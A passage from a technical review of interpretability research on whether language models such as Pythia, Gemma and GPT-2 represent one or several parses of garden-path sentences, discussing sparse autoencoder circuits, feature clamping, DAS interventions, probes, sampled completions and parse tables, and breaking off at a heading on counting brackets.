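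Each column of $W_d$ is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state. Raising a feature from 0 to 2 moves the rebuilt state by twice that column. Researchers can therefore read a feature, as they would a probe's output, and also change it. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns without annotated sentences, so nothing in its training favours subjects, objects or parser actions.

### Estimating what each feature does

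The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to set it to zero, run the model again and see how much $m$ changes. With tens of thousands of features at each layer, this would take too many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single gradient computation. For a feature with activation $a$, the estimated indirect effect is

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

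This multiplies the slope of $m$ at the current activation by the distance to zero. The estimate is exact if $m$ changes along a straight line and can be far off if it doesn't. Hanna and Mueller therefore used a version with integrated gradients, which measures the slope at several points between zero and $a$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = a \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left. \frac{\partial m}{\partial a} \right|_{\frac{k}{K}a}$$

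with $K = 10$. To see the difference, suppose that a feature has an activation of 2, that the probability of a comma is $\sigma(3a - 1)$, and that the probability of "was" does not depend on the feature. Setting the feature to zero would lower $m$ by 0.72. At $a = 2$ the curve is almost flat, so plain attribution patching gives an estimate of only 0.04. The version with integrated gradients gives 0.78.

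The features whose estimated effect passes a threshold, together with the links between them, form what Hanna and Mueller call a circuit. The method comes from work by Samuel Marks and colleagues. (In the published circuits, positive scores belong to features that favour "was", which is the opposite of what the printed formulas give.)

### What the circuits contain

In Pythia, the circuit has 65 features for NP/Z sentences and 155 for NP/S sentences. Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature by hand, after looking at the passages of ordinary text that activated it most, because they had found that language models label syntactic features poorly.

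Most of the features are word detectors in the embeddings and the first two layers, each active on one specific word. Some early features are a little more general and respond to nouns or past-tense verbs. Features that track a word's role in the sentence appear in the later layers.

| Layer | Feature responds to | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the word "the" | neither in particular |
| 3 | subjects of clauses that complete a verb like "knew" | "the song" is a subject |
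| 4 | objects and nouns after prepositions | "the song" or "the bill" is an object |
| 4 | possible ends of subordinate clauses | object if active at "bill", no object if active at "signed" |

The effects of the late features match their labels. Subject detectors favour "was" and object detectors favour a comma or full stop. The clause-end detector is active wherever the clause could end, given only the words so far. It comes closest to a parser's decision, because the two readings of an NP/Z sentence differ in where the first clause ends.

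Hanna and Mueller treat some of the early features as syntactically irrelevant heuristics, since a detector for "the" should not favour either reading. This may be too strict, because any model has to work out roles from words, and "the" after a verb signals that a noun phrase has begun, which is relevant to both readings. Removing that signal could easily lower the probabilities of a comma and "was" by different amounts, and the feature would then affect $m$. Features that activate seemingly at random or on almost all text are more troubling. They also affect the prediction, but in no consistent direction, and Hanna and Mueller left them out of the analysis.

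They also did not test the links in the circuit by intervention. The circuit therefore shows which features are influential, but doesn't establish how the model computes, for example, a clause end from the words "after" and "signed".

### How much of the preference the circuits explain

To check a circuit, Hanna and Mueller switched off every feature outside it and measured how much of the model's preference was left. For this purpose they measured the preference as a difference in logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Faithfulness is the average over sentences $x$ of

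$$\frac{m(C, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}{m(M, x) - m(\varnothing, x)}$$

where $C$ is the model with only the circuit's features, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all features off. A perfect circuit scores 1.

| Model | Ambiguity | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |
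| Gemma-2-2b | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |

A score of 0.20 means the circuit reproduces a fifth of the preference. The score of 3.48 is also a sign of missing features, even though it is above 1. Suppose some features push the preference up by 10 and others push it down by 8, so the full model's preference is 2. A circuit that captures 8 of the upward push and only 1 of the downward push has a preference of 7, and its faithfulness is 3.5. Hanna and Mueller think the NP/Z circuit lacks many of the features that favour the garden-path reading. The average is also sensitive to individual sentences, because the ratio becomes very large when the full model's preference is close to that of the model with no features.

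These scores are generous in one respect, because every feature in Pythia's embeddings and layer 0, and in Gemma's layers 0 to 2, stayed on whether or not it belonged to the circuit. Without these features, the model would lose information about which words the sentence contained, since a detector for a word that occurs in only one test sentence rarely passes the threshold. Reaching a score near 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

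The circuits can therefore support the claim that some syntactic features influence the preference, but not that the model works mainly through such features or lacks some other mechanism. If a model did keep something like a stack, the features representing it could be among the hundreds that nobody labelled.

### Clamping features

Hanna and Mueller next clamped three groups of labelled features in Pythia, holding each feature at a fixed value while the model ran. They tried to shift the model toward the reading it did not prefer.

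| Ambiguity | Target reading | At the verb | At the final noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | no object | clause-end detectors at 2.0 | subject detectors at 2.0, object detectors at 0, clause-end detectors at 0 |
| NP/S | object | detectors for verbs that take a clause at 0 | subject detectors at 0, object detectors at 2.0 |

Both preferences reversed. After the NP/Z edit, "was" became more probable than the comma, and after the NP/S edit, the full stop became more probable than "was". As a control, Hanna and Mueller clamped an equal number of randomly chosen features to the same values, which changed almost nothing.

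Eisape and colleagues did not report such a control for their edits of GPT-2. Random clamping is a better control for features the experiment switches on than for those it switches off, because a random feature is usually already at zero.

Hanna and Mueller then repeated the experiment on a larger collection of 7,952 NP/Z and 7,948 NP/S sentences. The original set had only 24 sentences per ambiguity because finding a circuit requires sentences of the same length with the same kind of word at each position. Clamping requires only knowing where the verb and the final noun are. The preferences reversed again, and random features again had no effect. The larger collection includes the original sentences, but they are a tiny part of it, so the features also work on sentences that weren't used to find them.

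The reversal is partly expected, because attribution patching selected these features for their estimated effect on the choice between the two continuations. The random features were not selected this way. The more informative results are that labels based on unrelated text correctly predicted the direction of the effect, and that the effect carried over to thousands of new sentences. A stricter control would clamp word detectors from the same circuit whose estimated effects are equally large.

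On the unedited sentences, the reading-specific features in Pythia's later layers had average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, so a value of 2.0 is five to seven times the average. (Those averages cover features for both readings, which is relevant to whether the model holds one parse or several.) The result therefore shows the effect of a large increase and is weaker evidence of what the features do at their normal strength. The attribution scores are better evidence of that because they estimate the effect of removing a feature's actual activation.

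#### The same edit in Gemma

Activations in Gemma's autoencoders are much larger, so Hanna and Mueller clamped features there to 100, which they consider not necessarily outside the normal range. For NP/Z sentences, they changed only the subject and object detectors at the final noun, and "was" still became more probable than the comma.

This edit left the verb's state unchanged, so it cannot have worked by making the verb look intransitive, as the earlier edits in GPT-2 might have.

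But the model also predicts the next word from the final noun. A feature that is active on subjects could just make a verb more probable as the next word. Clamping it at "bill" would then raise the probability of "was" even if the model never represented "the bill" as outside the first clause. Testing predictions several words later would help to show whether the feature affects the parse or only the next word. For example, if the edit still made a main verb more probable after "the bill that the senator wrote", its effect would have lasted through the relative clause.

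The NP/S edit in Gemma gave a weaker result. The probability of a full stop rose from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-3}$, and that of "was" fell to $1 \times 10^{-9}$. This reversed the preference between the two, but more than 99% of the probability is on other words. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other continuations have probably overtaken both. Some of these could fit the object reading, as in "The guitarist knew the song by heart", while others might fit neither reading. The paper does not list the most probable words after the edit, so readers cannot tell which reading, if either, they fit.

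### Swapping the value along one direction

Arora and colleagues asked whether a single direction in the hidden state is enough to switch the prediction. Six of their CausalGym tasks involve garden-path sentences. Each task pairs sentence beginnings that differ at one point and call for different next words. For example, "While the students dressed, the comedian" should continue with "was", and the same words without the comma should continue with "for".

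One sentence of the pair is the base, $b$, and the other is the source, $s$. Each intervention swaps the base's value along one direction for the source's:

$$h^{*} = h(b) + \big(h(s) \cdot a - h(b) \cdot a\big)\, a$$

where $a$ is a direction of length 1. Everything at right angles to $a$ stays as it was in the base. If $h(b) = (1, 4)$, $h(s) = (3, 7)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, the new state is $(3, 4)$.

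The effect is the log odds ratio

$$\log \left( \frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} \cdot \frac{P^{*}(y_s)}{P^{*}(y_b)} \right)$$

where $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the right next words for the base and the source, and $P^{*}$ is the probability after the swap. If "for" was four times as probable as "was" before the swap, and "was" is twice as probable as "for" afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 8 and the score is about 2.1. The researchers took the best word position at each layer and averaged the scores over layers.

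They compared several ways to choose the direction. One was to use the weight vector of a linear probe trained to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. Another, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the direction itself to make the model predict the source's next word. DAS is the only one of their methods that uses the model's output in training, and it had by far the largest effects.

That advantage may be misleading, because a method that trains on the output might be able to force any prediction. The researchers therefore added a control task in which the correct next word was "dog" for one kind of sentence and "give" for the other. No mechanism in the model should link a missing comma to "give". They subtracted the effect on this arbitrary task from the effect on the real one and called the difference selectivity, adapting the term from Hewitt and Liang.

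The table gives the results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9b. Accuracy is how often the unedited model gives the right next word a higher probability than the other word. Chance is 50%. The last column shows the effect of replacing the entire hidden state.

| What differs within a pair | Accuracy | DAS effect | DAS selectivity | Probe effect | Probe selectivity | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
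| NP/Z: comma or none | 98% | 16.11 | 1.35 | 2.52 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| NP/Z: comma or none, with relative clause | 85% | 17.55 | 5.03 | 1.54 | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| NP/Z: "slept" or "shot" | 81% | 5.37 | 2.04 | 2.55 | 3.30 | 3.27 |
| NP/Z: "slept" or "shot", with relative clause | 71% | 2.58 | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 1.86 |
| MV/RR: "who was" or nothing | 81% | 16.98 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| MV/RR: "who was" or nothing, longer phrase | 57% | 16.65 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 0.79 | 4.00 |

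Random directions scored at most 0.04 on these tasks, so the probe directions carry something that the model uses. The DAS effects need more caution. On the comma task, swapping one component had about four times the effect of swapping the whole state, measured on a logarithmic scale. Swapping the whole state inserts one that the model really produces, so the prediction changes by a natural amount. Swapping along one direction creates a mixture of two states, and DAS can search for the mixture that changes the output most. The control is another reason for caution, since subtracting the effect on the arbitrary task leaves only 1.35 of the 16.11.

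The verb task shows the reverse pattern. It contrasts verbs that cannot take an object, as in "As the criminal slept the woman", with verbs that can, as in "As the criminal shot the woman". The probe direction was more selective than the DAS direction in every model with 160 million parameters or more. (When selectivity is higher than the effect itself, the swap moved the arbitrary words in the wrong direction.) So for the contrast closest to the choice that an action probe makes, a simple probe found a direction that specifically influences the right words.

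A relative clause between the noun and the prediction, as in "the woman who told bad jokes", weakened the probe's effect on the verb task in all nine models. One reason may be that the models are also less accurate on these sentences, so there is less of a preference to transfer. Another may be that each intervention changes only one word position, so it cannot transfer all the information about the verb if that information has spread over several words by then.

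These scores do not establish what the directions represent. Arora and colleagues take the best position at each layer, so a swap in an early layer may act on the verb or the comma itself, transferring that token rather than a parse. Swaps at "woman" would be more informative because that word is the same in both sentences.

Their training and test sentences also draw on the same lists of words and phrases. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested DAS on sentences with entirely new vocabulary, using questions such as "who" clauses and words like "any" that need a negation or similar context. The directions it found did not carry over, whereas replacing whole activations gave consistent results on old and new vocabulary. The study did not cover garden-path sentences, but there is no obvious reason DAS would generalise better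 to them.

### Do sparse autoencoders miss the parse?

A sparse autoencoder processes each word's hidden state separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the features at different positions are independent:

$$P(f_1, \ldots, f_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(f_t)$$

A parse consists of relations between words, so methods that treat each word independently do not fit language. Temporal Feature Analysis is an alternative that splits each hidden state into two parts. The predictive part comes from an attention layer that looks back at earlier words, and the novel part is a sparse code for whatever remains.

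They compared the two methods on sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb but looks like a noun. This ambiguity differs from the three above but creates a garden path in the same way. They grouped words step by step according to how similar their Gemma-2-2b codes were. The codes of standard autoencoders gave groups that fit the misleading parse, in which "the old man" is a phrase, while the predictive codes gave groups that fit the correct parse.

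Another experiment compared the average codes of the subject, verb and object phrases in 50 garden-path sentences and 50 controls such as "The sailors man the boat", all written by GPT-5. The similarities between phrases differed greatly between the two kinds of sentence with standard autoencoders, but hardly at all with the predictive codes.

This doesn't contradict Hanna and Mueller's findings, although both studies use Gemma-2-2b and Mueller is an author of both. Similarity between whole codes depends on all the active features, most of which may concern word identity. A subject detector and an object detector would barely affect that similarity, even if they determined the next word. The result is a reason not to infer a parse from the overall code, but it doesn't show whether particular features carry syntactic information.

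The evidence for the predictive codes also has a gap. The predictive code at a word, like a hidden state, depends only on that word and earlier ones. The code for "man" is therefore the same in "The old man the boat", where it is a verb, and "The old man the nurse visited", where it is a noun. The groups can differ only in the codes for later words. Those codes are built from averages over earlier words, so neighbouring words late in a sentence may have similar codes whatever the sentence's structure.

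Lubana and colleagues take the match between garden-path and control sentences as a sign that the predictive codes capture the structure both kinds share, but codes that ignored the ambiguity would produce the same match. Sentences in which "the old man" is a phrase would distinguish the two explanations, because a code that tracks the parse should then group "man" with "old". Changing the codes on garden-path sentences and checking whether Gemma's predictions changed accordingly would provide stronger evidence, but the researchers did not do this.

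## Whether a model holds one parse or several before disambiguation

The statement that a language model holds several parses can mean at least three things. For the prefix "When the band left the party", they are:

- Output: the model gives substantial probability to continuations of both readings, such as "the fans went home" and "went on".
- Information: the hidden states contain information that is useful for both readings, for example that "party" could be an object and that it could be a subject.
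- Structure: the model keeps two distinct partial parses, each with its own weight, as Hale's parser does.

Most of the published evidence concerns output or information, although researchers often describe it as structural. For example, Eisape and colleagues wrote that GPT-2's behavior is consistent with a probabilistic parallel parser because it seems to keep both parses until the disambiguating word. In *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) cite that study among others as evidence that language models can maintain several parses, but add that how many they maintain is still poorly understood.

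Information in a hidden state may also have no effect on the output. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes transformers that learned to extract a number's digits in a given base, with 99.8% average accuracy. Their hidden states represented quantities from the mathematical solution, but the answer did not depend on those quantities along the route the researchers tested.

### Averaging over parses

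If a model does keep several weighted parses, its next-word probability is an average over them. Timkey and colleagues write it as

$$P(w \mid \text{prefix}) = \sum_{s} P(w \mid s, \text{prefix}) \; P(s \mid \text{prefix})$$

where $s$ runs over the possible parses of the prefix and $P(s \mid \text{prefix})$ is the weight of each.

Suppose that the object parse of "When the band left the party" has a weight of 0.9 and the no-object parse a weight of 0.1. The word "was" has a probability of 0.001 under the object parse and 0.3 under the no-object parse. Then

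$$P(\textit{was}) = 0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0309$$

which is a surprisal of 5.0 bits. A model committed to the object parse would give "was" a probability of 0.001, or 10.0 bits. The less likely parse supplies 97% of the probability of "was", so even a small weight matters. With a weight of 0.01 for the no-object parse, the surprisal is 8.0 bits. With a weight of 0.001 it is 9.6 bits, which would be hard to tell from full commitment.

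The calculation does not work in reverse, because many different models give "was" the same probability.

| Model | Calculation | P("was") | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parses, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.0309 | 5.0 bits |
| Two parses, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.1505 | 0.0309 | 5.0 bits |
| One underspecified state | σ(−3.445) | 0.0309 | 5.0 bits |
| Object parse only | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |

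The underspecified state in the third row records only that a noun phrase has followed a verb that can take an object. If "was" follows in 3.09% of such cases in the training text, a model can learn that frequency as a single number. Training rewards accurate next-word probabilities, however the model computes them.

Zhou and colleagues call this property of surprisal representation agnosticism. They describe a way to split a word's surprisal into two parts, which shows what the total hides:

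$$S(w) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(s \mid \text{prefix}, w) \,\big\|\, P(s \mid \text{prefix})\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(w \mid s, \text{prefix})\big]$$

The first term measures how far the word shifts the weights of the parses. The second is the word's surprisal under each parse, averaged using the new weights. In the first row of the table, the weight of the no-object parse rises from 0.1 to 0.97 at "was", and the first term is 3.0 of the 5.0 bits and the second is 2.0. In the second row, the terms are 2.1 and 2.9 bits. The underspecified state has no weights to shift, so all 5.0 bits are in the second term.

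A single number is enough to predict one word, but a model also has to predict everything after it. The state at "party" would need much more information about both readings if it alone had to determine the probabilities of all possible continuations. In a transformer it doesn't have to, because later tokens can attend to "left" and "party" again and work out the structure then. A model could therefore predict accurately throughout the sentence without holding a complete parse at "party".

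### Completions sampled from the model

The claim about outputs is the easiest to test. In *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, Aina and Linzen (2021) had the small version of GPT-2 and an LSTM trained on Wikipedia finish ambiguous sentences, then counted the readings. The prompts came from 20 NP/S and 20 NP/Z sentences that Grodner and colleagues had used with human readers.

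The model completed each prompt 100 times, sampling one word at a time from its output distribution. An automatic dependency parser then labelled the ambiguous noun in each completed sentence as an object or a subject. After "The scientist proved the theory", for example, GPT-2 produced both "through two experiments", which makes "the theory" an object, and "was correct", which makes it a subject.

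| Ambiguity | Reading counted | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/S | noun is the subject of a clause | 27% | 19% |
| NP/Z | noun is the subject, verb has no object | 3% | 4% |

Results varied widely across the NP/S prompts, and for some of them most completions had the clause reading. A third set tested words that can be a noun or a verb, such as "suit" in "Mary thinks that the pants suit". On average, about 40% of these completions had the verb reading, again with large differences between prompts. When an NP/S or NP/Z prompt contained a disambiguating cue, such as "that" or a comma, nearly all completions had the correct reading.

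For NP/S sentences, this is good evidence for the output claim. The models produced both readings after the same prompt, so the mixture did not come from averaging over sentences. But the mixture does not show that the models held two parses at once. The hidden states at the end of the prompt are the same in all 100 runs, so the difference in readings comes from which words are sampled.

The NP/Z result is much weaker. In a manual check of 80 NP/Z completions, the automatic labels were right 95% of the time, and most of the disagreements were sentences whose structure the annotator found unclear. An error rate of about 5% is as large as the 3–4% in the table, although the check covered all types of prompt, not just the ambiguous ones. Also, if the true rate for a prompt is 3%, there is a 5% chance that 100 completions contain no examples. These figures fit both a parallel parser that gives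 the no-object parse little weight and a model that has almost committed to the object. This is a problem because most work with action probes uses NP/Z sentences.

Other ways of choosing words make a model look more committed to one reading. When Aina and Linzen favoured high-probability words during sampling, the share of clause readings for NP/S prompts fell, from 27% to as little as 22% for GPT-2. They also searched for a single high-probability completion of each prompt, and 25% of GPT-2's completions and 10% of the LSTM's had the clause reading. A single completion shows only one reading of a prompt, even if the model also gives probability to others.

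They also compared the share of clause readings with the NP/S garden-path effect in surprisal. The two were strongly negatively correlated (−0.70 for GPT-2 and −0.81 for the LSTM). This supports both measures, but both come from the same output distribution, so their agreement is not evidence about the hidden states.

#### Errors after the disambiguating word

The most informative completions for the structure claim may be the faulty ones. When an NP/Z prompt included the disambiguating word but no comma, the models sometimes wrote sentences like these:

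- "As the couple danced the tango began, the paparazzi swooned."
- "Once the child played the piano was ours, it was somewhat expected."

In the first sentence, "the tango" is correctly the subject of "began", but the model then adds a comma and another main clause, as if "As the couple danced the tango began" were one subordinate clause. Aina and Linzen estimate that this happened in 25% of such completions for GPT-2 and 8% for the LSTM. When there was also a comma after the first verb, the rate was 0.01%, so the models do not generally write sentences this way. They interpret the error as a lingering effect of the object reading and difficulty in placing the clause boundary.

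A parser with two complete parses should not make this error. If "began" is possible only under the no-object parse, that parse gets all the weight at "began", and it has the first clause ending at "danced". The errors suggest that the models can change a noun's role without moving the clause boundary to match. But they could also come from a simpler learned pattern, since in most written text a clause that starts with "As" or "Once" ends at a comma.

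### Features for both readings

Hanna and Mueller looked for both readings inside the model, because a model can assign some probability to two continuations without explicitly representing either structure. They count a model as holding several readings if an ambiguous prefix activates features for more than one, such as both subject and object detectors at the final noun.

Pythia-70m met this condition. Hanna and Mueller examined the labelled features in layers 3 to 5 that favour one reading or the other, found as described in the previous section. For both NP/Z and NP/S sentences, the features for each reading had an average activation between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of them were active. Such features are inactive on almost all text, so Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model explicitly represents both readings.

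Part of this result follows from how they chose the features. A feature's estimated effect is its activation times a slope, so a feature that stays at zero has no estimated effect and cannot enter the circuit. They then measured activations on the same ambiguous sentences, so every chosen feature had to be active at least some of the time. The more informative findings are that the circuit contained features for both readings and that so many of them were active, because the method guaranteed neither.

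Averaging over sentences can also make a model that commits to one parse look as if it holds several. If 12 of 24 sentences activate only object features and the other 12 activate only subject features, both averages are above zero, even though the model commits to one reading of each sentence.

The percentages are stronger evidence than the average activations. If no sentence activates features for both readings, and a share $a$ of the sentences activates object features, then

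$$\text{object features active} \le a, \qquad \text{subject features active} \le 1 - a$$

If the model strictly committed to one parse on every sentence, the two percentages would add up to at most 100%, so they could not both exceed 50%. Hanna and Mueller's figures rule this out, provided that the percentages are averages over individual sentences, which the paper does not spell out. The argument would fail if a feature counted as active because one sentence in the set activated it. Counts for each sentence would settle the matter.

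Features for both readings may be active in one sentence without conflicting. The clause-end detector supports the no-object reading at "signed" and the object reading at "bill". It responds to every possible clause end, so it can be correct at both words without the model comparing two parses of the whole prefix.

It would help to compare this with an unambiguous case such as "After the politician rejected the bill", where "the bill" has to be an object. If the subject detectors are just as active there as after "signed the bill", their activity does not indicate that the model is holding a second parse. Hanna and Mueller ran this kind of check on their probes but do not report it for the features.

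The feature activations do not seem to track the probability of each reading. Pythia prefers the object continuation for NP/Z sentences and the clause continuation for NP/S sentences, yet the largest average activation is only about one and a half times the smallest. Features also differ in how strongly each unit of activation affects the output, so a higher activation need not mean a more probable reading.

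#### Parts of parses and whole parses

Separate detectors for subjects, objects and clause ends support the information claim. The structure claim would also require the detected features to be grouped by parse. In the no-object parse of "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "signed" and "bill" is a subject, whereas in the object parse "bill" is the object of "signed" and belongs to the same clause.

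Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the clause ending at "signed" and 0.1 to "bill" being a subject. The table compares a model that keeps two whole parses with one that stores these two probabilities independently.

| Clause ends at "signed" | "Bill" is a subject | Two whole parses | Independent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| no | no | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.09 |
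| no | yes | 0 | 0.09 |

The two models make the same predictions about each fact taken alone, so average activations cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the impossible combinations. The last row, where the noun is a subject but the clause has not ended, matches the faulty completions from GPT-2 and the LSTM. This match is only suggestive, because GPT-2 and the LSTM are different models from Pythia and their errors could have other explanations.

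### Action probes on the same sentences

Hanna and Mueller's other evidence comes from action probes they trained on Pythia-70m and applied to the verb and the final noun. On average, the probes favoured the verb–object arc for NP/Z sentences and GEN for NP/S sentences. They gave both actions at least moderate probability in every layer except the last, where they parse poorly.

Hanna and Mueller call the verb–object arc LEFT-ARC instead of RIGHT-ARC, but this is probably only a difference in naming. Their main text describes LEFT-ARC as making the first word a dependent of the second, which is the verb–object arc if the first word is the top item, "bill". The results also make sense only on this reading, because the probes mostly chose LEFT-ARC on sentences that require an object. Under the standard meaning, the probes would have been treating "rejected" as a dependent of "bill", which is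 unlikely given their good attachment scores.

A more serious problem is that the uncertainty may come from the probe rather than the language model. A probe trained on newspaper text learns how often each action is correct for a given kind of input. If 60% of the verb–noun pairs that the probe cannot distinguish take an arc next, a well-trained probe will give the arc a probability of 0.6, even if the language model holds only one parse and the probe cannot detect which one.

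The embeddings provide a natural control because they contain no context, so they cannot represent either parse of the sentence. The probes still gave probability to both actions there, which must reflect what they have learned about particular verbs and nouns. Similar probabilities in Pythia's later layers could have the same source, so evidence for two parses would have to come from how the probabilities change between the embeddings and those layers.

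The unambiguous sentences support the same conclusion, since the probes gave some probability to the excluded reading there too. If GEN received a probability of 0.3 after "signed the bill" and 0.2 after "rejected the bill", only the difference of 0.1 could reflect the ambiguity. GEN is also a poor measure of the no-object reading, because it is correct when the object has a modifier still to come as well.

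These probabilities are also averages over sentences. A mean of 0.6 for the arc could come from a probe that gives 0.6 every time, or from one that assigns all the probability to the arc on 60% of sentences and to GEN on the rest. According to Diego-Simón and colleagues, researchers have mostly judged syntactic probes by scores averaged over large corpora, so the problem is common. Plotting the probability for each sentence would distinguish the two cases.

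The probes do not provide fully independent support for the feature results. Hanna and Mueller found that many of the same features drive both the probe's choice and the model's prediction, and they reasonably treat this overlap as a sign that the methods agree. But if a feature such as the object detector does not distinguish a reading the model holds from one that is merely possible, a probe that relies on that feature will have the same weakness.

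### Representing and recognising ambiguity

Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it. A model represents an ambiguity if it holds several interpretations of a partial sentence. To recognise the ambiguity, it would also need a mechanism that treats those interpretations as mutually exclusive or decides between them. Hanna and Mueller conclude that language models represent ambiguities, but they leave open whether the models also recognise them.

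A model could have active features for both meanings of a phrase and still process it like an unambiguous one. This matters for tasks such as understanding a pun, where the listener has to notice that a phrase has two meanings.

The distinction also matters for the structure claim, because the weights of competing parses must add up to 1. When one parse gains weight, the others must lose it, whereas independent subject and object detectors could both be strong or both be weak. Evidence that the model recognizes the ambiguity might be a feature that responds to different kinds of ambiguous prefixes, or a mechanism through which increasing the subject detectors' activation reduces the object detectors' activation in later layers.

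### Changing the weight of one reading

A more decisive test would change the weight of one reading and check whether the structure of the other remains. Timkey and colleagues note that researchers cannot directly set the number of parses in models like GPT-2, because any syntactic representations there are implicit. Timkey and colleagues therefore use models with explicit parses, so that they can limit the number. A feature or direction that belongs to one reading would still allow at least an indirect test in models like GPT-2.

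Suppose researchers weaken only the object features at "party". If the model averages over two parses, their weights might move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, but the predictions within each parse would stay the same. The table adds two more invented next words to the earlier example.

| Next word | Object parse | No-object parse | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
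| "was" | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0309 | 0.1505 |
| "began" | 0.0002 | 0.06 | 0.0062 | 0.0301 |
| comma | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.361 | 0.205 |

"Was" and "began" both become almost five times as probable, and "was" remains five times as probable as "began". The comma becomes less probable, and the same two weights determine by how much. An edit that only made "was" more likely would not produce this pattern. Researchers could estimate the probabilities for the no-object parse from the version with a comma, "When the band left, the party", although the comma may affect some predictions by itself.

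The opposite edit, removing the no-object features, should raise the surprisal of "was" from 5.0 bits to nearly 10.0 and leave the continuations of the object reading almost unchanged.

If the model instead stores a single value between "object" and "subject", no edit can weaken one reading without strengthening the other. If it stores nothing specific to the no-object parse, weakening the object features should spread probability over a wide range of words, many of which fit neither reading. The comparison should also extend beyond the next word. After the edit, the model should be able to finish the sentence without misplacing the clause boundary, and a probe not used in the edit should still find the features of the untouched parse.

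The published edits do not show whether a model holds one parse or several before disambiguation. To favour the no-object reading in NP/Z sentences, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject detectors on and the object detectors off at the same time, then measured the effect on two next words. The gradient edits by Eisape and colleagues use a probe whose action probabilities add up to 1, so an edit that makes GEN more probable must make the arcs less probable under the probe. Ding replaced whole hidden states of the noun phrase in much larger models, which removes everything specific to one reading and inserts what is specific to the other.

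A test of this kind could show that the readings are separate, but not that their weights are right, because nobody knows the correct weights for an English prefix. Artificial data avoid this problem. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), researchers trained a transformer on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. For every sequence, they could calculate the probability that an ideal observer would assign to each state. A linear map recovered these probabilities from the transformer's activations closely enough to reproduce their fractal pattern. The equivalent for parsing would be to train a model on sentences from a grammar with known probabilities and recover the weights of competing parses from the model.

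## Stacks and parse tables in models trained on artificial grammars

Researchers write the grammar of an artificial language themselves, so they can calculate the correct parser state after every symbol and look for it in a model's hidden states. They can also control how ambiguous the language is. Many of these grammars are context-free, meaning that each rule expands one symbol into a sequence of symbols, such as a sentence into a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

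The action probes assume a parser that uses a stack and follows one analysis at a time. A parser can instead store the parts of many analyses at once in a table of spans.

### One string, five trees

Suppose a grammar has a single symbol A, which becomes "A A" with probability 0.4 and the letter "x" with probability 0.6. The string "xxxx" then has five trees, and a parser with one stack builds only one of them. After the second "x", the parser either joins the first two letters or leaves them apart, and it needs a second stack to keep both options open. A string of ten letters has 4,862 trees, so keeping a separate stack for each tree soon becomes impractical.

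A parse table has one entry for each span of adjacent letters and each symbol that can produce it. "xxxx" has only ten spans, and a string of ten letters has 55. Dynamic programming fills in the shortest spans first and reuses those entries to compute longer ones. In the inside–outside algorithm, each entry holds an inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$, the probability that symbol $A$ produces exactly the words from $i$ to $j$. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, write it as

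$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{B,C}\;\sum_{k=i}^{j-1} P(A \to B\,C)\;\alpha(B,i,k)\;\alpha(C,k+1,j)$$

The sums run over all rules for $A$ and all places $k$ to split the span. The string "xx" has only one split, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144.

| Span | Number of such spans in "xxxx" | Trees for each | Inside probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| xx | 3 | 1 | 0.144 |
| xxx | 2 | 2 | 0.069 |
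| xxxx | 1 | 5 | 0.041 |

Each of the five trees has a probability of about 0.0083. The last row is their sum, although the algorithm never lists them.

A second pass computes the outside probability, the probability of everything around a span if $A$ fills it. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities and dividing by the probability of the whole string gives the probability that the span is a phrase. For the first two letters, the outside probability is 0.115, which gives 0.144 × 0.115 / 0.041, or about 0.4. This is correct because two of the five equally probable trees join those letters.

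For "When the band left the party", a table would contain "the party" once, as a noun phrase that both readings share. It would also contain both "left" and "left the party" as complete verb phrases. If the next word were "went", the entry for "left the party" would keep its inside probability, but its outside probability would fall to zero.

Such a table suits a model whose hidden states don't change once computed. An inside probability depends only on the words in the span, so the model could compute it at the span's last word and store it there. Only the outside probabilities change with each new word, and the model could recompute those at later tokens. A model with this table would hold several parses in the structural sense, because the entries and the rules together determine the weight of every whole parse.

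### Counting brackets

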